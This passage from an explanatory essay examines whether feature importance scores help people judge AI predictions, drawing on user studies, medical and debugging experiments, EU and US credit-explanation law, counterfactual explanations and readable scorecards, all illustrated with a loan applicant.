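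Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a different problem with earlier studies. Explanations had improved decisions only where the AI alone was more accurate than both people working alone and people working with the AI. Then anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve the results. If a model is right 90% of the time and an officer 60%, even a meaningless explanation could raise her accuracy by persuading her to stop using her own judgment.

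They therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people on three datasets. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, as the loan officer does in the table.

### The prediction and the explanation

To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, an experiment must show some people the prediction alone. Alufaisan and colleagues ran such an experiment with 300 people, who judged either whether people in US census data had high incomes or whether criminal defendants had reoffended. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation.

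With the census data, seeing the prediction made people more accurate than having no AI, but adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further. With the defendants' records, neither the prediction nor the explanation made a significant difference. The model was only about 69% accurate on those records, and people without AI were already right about 64% of the time, so there was little to gain from its advice. The explanations were if-then rules produced by a method related to LIME, so these results are indirect evidence about scores.

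In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 participants to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing each. The explanation was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI's answer.

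| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. In a second experiment with 100 people, those without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the four groups with AI. Neither heatmaps nor text explanations significantly changed accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone. However, each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

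#### Attention to importance scores

One reason for these results may be that people hardly read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some also saw importance scores, shown as text, a bar chart or highlighted entries in the student's data.

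In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted the AI, and 87% of the people tested missed it. Yet people did not seem careless, because their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. The AI had agreed with the person's first choice in every case with the hidden instruction, and people generally took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A loan officer who already intends to decline an applicant might therefore not notice that the scores give a strange reason for doing so.

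When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw explanations as bar charts or text were more likely to switch to its answer than those who saw no explanation. Highlighting had no significant effect. Across all the groups, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. People with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched almost as often when it was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

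Some of the difference in switching between formats could come from the models used rather than the formats themselves. The groups with bar charts and text took part in a later round that used a real model, while the other two groups had a simulated one.

A second paper from the same project, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), reports on 298 people, some of whom also seem to be in the earlier analysis. Highlighting important features did not significantly affect how often people accepted wrong advice. People accepted wrong advice more often if they had made their own choice first, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. Their stated trust in the AI correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they agreed with it.

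This test made it hard for the explanations to help people, because the software highlighted the three features that best fitted the AI's suggestion, even when the researchers had deliberately made that suggestion wrong. Anyone looking for signs of a mistake would have seen only evidence for the suggestion. Real importance scores can include features that count against a prediction, and these might have given some people a reason to doubt it.

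#### Text explanations and pooled results

Two other papers from 2026 tested written explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found no effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured appropriate reliance, which means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Explanations increased it by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. According to the paper, the improvement in appropriate reliance is not evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

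Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, are consistent with this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no effect on performance from adding explanations to AI predictions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. These averages combine very different tasks and explanations, so they do not rule out a benefit in particular settings.

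### Doctors reading chest X-rays

In medicine, the results depend heavily on the explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. All had training in reading X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. They saw a quarter of the cases with the advice alone and the rest with a written explanation, a heatmap of importance scores for regions of the image, or both.

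Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. Kayser and colleagues then grouped the cases by how much correct medical information each explanation contained, as rated by three radiologists. An explanation could be mostly correct even if the diagnosis was wrong, or poor even if the diagnosis was right.

| AI's diagnosis | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
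| Right | May make the doctor doubt good advice | Supports good advice |
| Wrong | May alert the doctor to the mistake | May persuade the doctor to accept the mistake |

When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the diagnosis, heatmaps lowered doctors' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the two matched, heatmaps combined with text raised accuracy by 4.3 or 6.3 points, depending on the comparison. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped doctors reject the diagnosis.

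These ratings measure medical correctness, not whether the heatmaps were faithful to the model. But they show why more convincing explanations can be dangerous. A doctor cannot know in advance whether a good explanation accompanies a right or wrong diagnosis, and improving every explanation would also make the wrong diagnoses more persuasive.

Written explanations caused the most over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Yet the doctors ranked text first and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. They also thought the AI was less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although its accuracy was the same.

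Other medical studies have had mixed results. Kayser and colleagues cite one in which visual explanations improved diagnoses by doctors who were not specialists in the task, and another in which maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance.

### When explanations improved decisions

Cohen and colleagues found the clearest improvement with written explanations of logic questions. They gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also read a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The second group was more accurate than the AI, so its members cannot have improved simply by following the AI more often.

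| | Answer alone | Answer with text explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The explanations probably helped on the logic questions because people could check the argument against the question and reject the answer if they found a false step. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes on those questions. On the visual puzzles, people with text explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate among the groups with AI, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The two experiments used different language models, so the quality of the explanations may also have differed.

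Alufaisan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did better with explanations than with predictions alone. One was the experiment on the fat content of meals. In the other, by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. In both, people could look at the photograph or the text and judge whether the explanation made sense. In most of the studies without an improvement, people used tables of facts about people or property to predict outcomes that those facts did not determine.

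Importance scores for a loan resemble the second group of tasks. The officer can see from "High debt: +35" what the model counted, but she can't work out from the applicant's data whether the applicant will repay. The score could help her in a narrower way if she had information the model lacked. If she knew that the applicant had paid off the debt last week, for example, she would see that a large part of the risk score rested on outdated information. Experiments that give everyone the same table of data are unlikely to detect this benefit, because it depends on the officer's own knowledge.

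### Finding faults in a model

Developers, by contrast, use the scores to check whether a model relies on something it should not. Models often learn spurious cues, which predict the outcome in the training data but have no real connection with it. A single strange explanation can be enough to make developers investigate.

In a 2016 paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether LIME could show people that a classifier was relying on the background of an image. They trained the classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each image that contributed to the prediction, only 3 trusted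 it and 25 mentioned snow.

This shows that scores can help people recognise a bad model, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and takes up a separate part of the photograph, and nearly half of the students had thought of it without LIME.

Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that attribution methods could reveal a model's reliance on an image's background, but could not conclusively identify mislabeled training examples. They also asked people to judge whether image classifiers were ready for use. The participants mostly relied on the classifiers' predictions and failed to identify defective models from the attributions.

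*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a 2022 paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, examined whether explanations help users detect spurious cues they don't already know about. The researchers planted such cues in training images and confirmed that the models relied on them. The explanation methods they tested, including feature attribution, were ineffective at exposing unknown cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also point to a spurious cue that the model did not use, which would send a developer looking for a nonexistent fault.

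A similar fault could occur in a lender's data. Suppose clerks once rounded incomes to the nearest thousand pounds, and many of the loans from that period went unpaid. Newer records give exact incomes, and most of those loans were repaid. A model could learn to treat a round number as a sign of risk. The chart would show a large score for income, which would look reasonable because the score doesn't show whether the model is using the amount or the rounding.

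A developer who suspected the rounding could change an income from £24,000 to £24,010 and see whether the risk score fell, but without that suspicion she would have little reason to try. Even a visible oddity may not make someone suspicious. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, a data scientist noticed the strange effect of being 38 and decided that it made sense.

An explanation can also hide a model's faults. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones that did not. People trusted the same model almost ten times as much when they saw the misleading explanations.

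## What should a person affected by a decision be told?

A lender should tell a declined applicant which facts its system used, how they led to the refusal and which changes would have led to a loan. Importance scores help with the first but much less with the other two. EU and US law both give people a right to some explanation, but neither requires a score for each feature.

### The EU judgment on credit scoring

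A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy. As an explanation, CK received a score and a statement that the company had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to an Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

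In 2019, another Austrian court found that the company had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The company gave no further information, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

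The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

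An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores covering a full year, so she could check the company's account. These disclosures would help a specialist verify the score, but the CJEU did not adopt them as its standard.

The judges suggested that, in a profiling case like this one, the Austrian court could accept something simpler, an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. They left this choice to the national court and did not require such an explanation for every automated decision.

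The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking for it. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied people access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

### The applicant's scores under the EU standard

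A court could apply the judgment's reasoning to importance scores, although the judgment does not mention them. Suppose the lender sends our applicant only three scores: 35 for high debt, 25 for low income and 5 for the late payment.

She can see which facts the model used and check them for mistakes. But the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says a company must explain how it used the data as well as which data it used. The list's 35 and 25 don't appear in the lender's formula, and the list leaves out both the 30 points for low income combined with high debt and the limit of 40.

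Feature importance scores also don't show whether different data would have changed the decision. A rejected loan applicant can't work out by subtraction whether a higher income would have got her the loan. A court could reasonably find a list of these scores concise but not informative enough.

A lender could even repeat the answer that CK received. If it calculates Shapley values for the refusal instead of the risk score, income and debt get 0.5 each. The lender could accurately summarize those values as "We gave your income and debt equal weight", but the applicant would be little better able than CK to contest the decision.

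### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act covers more decisions made partly by people. *Article 86* lets a person request an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 applies only where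 EU law does not already provide the same right.

The text of the amended AI Act suggests that an applicant can already use Article 86, but this is uncertain. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, applies the Act from 2 August 2026 with a list of exceptions that does not include Article 86. The law firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August as the start date for all remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone.

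However, the rules for classifying credit scoring systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A lender could argue that no credit scoring system is legally high-risk before then, so the right to an explanation does not yet apply. An applicant could reply that lawmakers chose which provisions to delay and did not include this one. The official text on EUR-Lex justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but a lender can explain a refusal without either. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

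### Specific reasons under US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender can state the reasons at once or tell the applicant that she may request them. It cannot simply tell her that she failed to reach the required score.

The reasons a lender gives for a decision must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to a rule quoted in guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024). A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would break this rule, so the law in effect requires explanations to be faithful. The CFPB added that notices giving these reasons help reveal discrimination and let people correct mistakes or improve their credit.

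Lenders must also explain their own decision, not just a credit score they bought. Under Regulation B's official commentary, which the CFPB quoted in the same guidance, listing the main factors behind a low credit score does not satisfy this duty. For example, our applicant's credit score might have fallen mainly because of her late payment, even though the lender's model declined her because of her income and debt.

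#### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to algorithms. In the 2022 circular, it barred lenders from using complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The CFPB also warned in that circular that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations.

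Under the 2023 circular, a lender could not tick the nearest item on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if the real reason was something else. For instance, if an algorithm rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) criticised the circular for showing "overt suspicion" towards AI, but described it as applying existing duties to every kind of technology.

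The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It did not identify an error in either one. It said its policy was to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". A trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), mentions a new circular from May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 one. Other reports of this circular are hard to find, so its existence is doubtful.

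The duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

#### The 2026 amendment

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes:

- The regulation no longer treats a neutral practice as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group.
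- The ban on discouraging people from applying for credit is narrower.
- Companies face new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The amendment to Regulation B did not change the section on refusal notices, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, strongly opposes the amendment, so it had no reason to understate its effects. A lawsuit to overturn the amendment is pending.

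Enforcement may still weaken, because the CFPB announced in its 2025 notice that it was cutting its enforcement to what the law requires. People can also sue lenders under the Act, but an applicant who receives a vague or false reason may not know that anything is wrong.

### From scores to reason codes

To turn scores into reasons, a lender's software typically takes these steps:

1. Calculate how much each feature counted against the applicant, compared with some reference group.
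2. Combine related features, such as several measures of debt.
3. Rank the results and keep the largest, usually no more than four.
4. Replace each one with a standard phrase, such as "delinquent credit obligations".

The second step alone can change the main reason. If income scores 15 and two measures of debt score 12 and 11, income ranks first until the software adds the two debt scores, which puts debt first with 23.

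The choice of reference group matters even more. Regulation B's official commentary gives two examples of acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. The commentary describes systems with separate points for each factor, but our loan model has joint points, so the table below divides them using Shapley values. The second row uses the 100 applicants from the first section.

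| Comparison group | Low income | High debt | Late payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed, with a score of 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Low income |
| All 100 applicants | 22.6 | 33.6 | 2.0 | High debt |

In this model, everyone with a score of 35 has high debt and a late payment, so they differ from our applicant only in income. One lender could therefore give "low income" as the reason and another "high debt" for the same applicant and model, each using a method from the commentary. Under the commentary, a lender may not omit a principal reason, but which reasons count as principal depends on the method the lender uses.

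The final step removes more information. If the letter lists debt, income and the late payment, the applicant can't tell that she would have been declined even without the late payment, so she might spend months trying to get it off her record. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. Under the commentary, it can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

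A phrase is occasionally more informative than the scores. One standard reason in the sample forms, "excessive obligations in relation to income", describes the 30 joint points better than separate scores for income and debt do. It is still inexact, because the model adds 20 points for high debt whatever the applicant earns.

### Explanations and perceived justice

Binns and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, studied how just people considered automated decisions that came with different kinds of explanation. The participants read about invented cases, including loan applications. The explanations were of four kinds, which might look like this for our applicant:

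| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Input influence | High debt counted strongly against you, and low income counted against you |
| Statistics about similar people | 40% of applicants with your level of income failed to repay |
| Similar case | An earlier applicant with a similar income and debt failed to repay |
| Sensitivity | Without the high debt, you would have got the loan |

When each participant saw only one kind of explanation, the kind made little difference to how just they thought the decision was, and the situation mattered more. The kind made more difference when participants saw several, and explanations based on a similar case tended to do worst. Some participants objected to decisions that generalised from other people, and others found it undignified to be judged by a number. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain automated decisions.

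A real applicant usually gets one letter, so the first result is probably more relevant. It gives a lender little reason to choose one explanation over another in the hope that people will consider it fairer. The participants also had not been refused anything themselves. Their sense of justice does not test an explanation's content, since an applicant might consider a letter fair because it omitted the rule that harmed her most.

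### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant's most practical question is what would have got her the loan, and the lender can answer it by running its model on changed versions of her application. Either lower debt or a higher income would have been enough, but removing the late payment would not have been.

These statements are exact and need no reference group or rule for dividing joint points. They also closely match the CJEU's suggestion about showing how different data would have changed the result.

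Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change, without requiring companies to reveal the whole model. Their software looks for the changed application x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, x′ is the changed one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the applicant needs. The distance d measures how much x′ differs from x. The software raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

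The advice depends on the distance formula, which has to put changes in debt and income on a common scale. One method divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. Suppose debts typically vary by £5,000 and incomes by £10,000, and the applicant could get the loan with either £4,000 less debt or £6,000 more income. The debt change has a distance of 0.8 and the income change 0.6, so the software would recommend a higher income, even if reducing her debt would be easier for her.

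*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) also points out that changing a database entry may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that one action may change several entries at once. The advice also depends on the model staying the same. If the lender retrains it or lowers its limit before she applies again, she could do everything the letter suggested and still be declined.

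A counterfactual also describes the model incompletely, although most participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues thought one showed which features were most influential. Giving several counterfactuals helps, but a lender can't list every combination of changes when a model has dozens of features. The lender may also worry that competitors could use the answers to copy its model. Eight answers would be enough to work out the whole formula for our three-feature model.

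Sometimes the smallest change that would alter a decision reveals a fault in the model, even though it is useless as advice to the applicant. In the earlier example of a model that learned to penalise round numbers, that change might be an income of £24,010 instead of £24,000. A large importance score for income would not have revealed this fault.

### Readable models

Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders and others should use readable models from the start. An explanation that matched an opaque model completely could replace it, but one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

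Rudin also disputed the idea that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain opaque models of loan repayment. Her team entered a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

We could print our loan model as a scorecard without losing information if the rule for the combination had its own line.

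| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 10 |
| Low income | 10 |
| High debt | 20 |
| Low income and high debt together | 30 |
| Late payment | 5 |
| **Total (limit: 40)** | **75** |

With this table, the applicant can work out every counterfactual herself. If her debt were not high, she would lose both the 20 points and the 30 points and score 25. She could also object to the 30-point rule, which she could not have discovered from a list of three scores.

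Rudin's first argument applies best to explanations that imitate a model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because "without the high debt, you would have scored 25" is true even if the model is opaque. An exact Shapley value is not a faulty copy of the model either, although it leaves a lot out.

Her claim about accuracy may not hold for every lender. If an opaque model were right about one more applicant in every hundred, it would make 1,000 more correct decisions in every 100,000, including approvals for some applicants whom a simpler model would have wrongly declined. A lender can test for such a gain by building the best readable model it can and comparing its accuracy with the opaque model's.

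Readable models can also be hard to understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton pointed out that simple models often need heavily processed features to compete with neural networks, and such features may mean nothing to an applicant. In the property price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A clear scorecard makes an unjust rule easier to find, but someone still has to challenge it.

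### What to send with a score

If the lender can print its scorecard, it has no need for importance scores. If its model is too complex for that, the counterfactuals should come first and the scores second, because she can act on the counterfactuals without knowing how anyone calculated them. A letter to our applicant could read:

> We declined your application because it received a risk score of 75, and we decline scores above 40. Our system used your low income, your high debt and one late payment. Low income and high debt together add more points than they do separately. We would have approved the loan if your debt had not been high, which would have made your score 25, or if your income had not been low, which would have made it 35. Without the late payment, your score would have been 70 and we would still have declined you. If any of these facts is wrong, or there is something we should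 know about them, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision. We may change our system before you next apply.

The lender would also have to tell her the thresholds for low income and high debt so that she knows what to aim for. With a larger model, the lender could list the few changes she is most likely to be able to make and let her ask about others.

It could then add the scores: "Your score is higher than that of an applicant with none of these problems. High debt accounts for 35 points of the difference, low income for 25 and the late payment for 5. The debt and income figures split 30 points that apply only when an applicant has both problems, so they do not show how far your score would fall if only one of them changed."

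That note is longer than the three scores it explains. A lender that finds it too long for a letter would do better to leave out the scores than to send them without the note.
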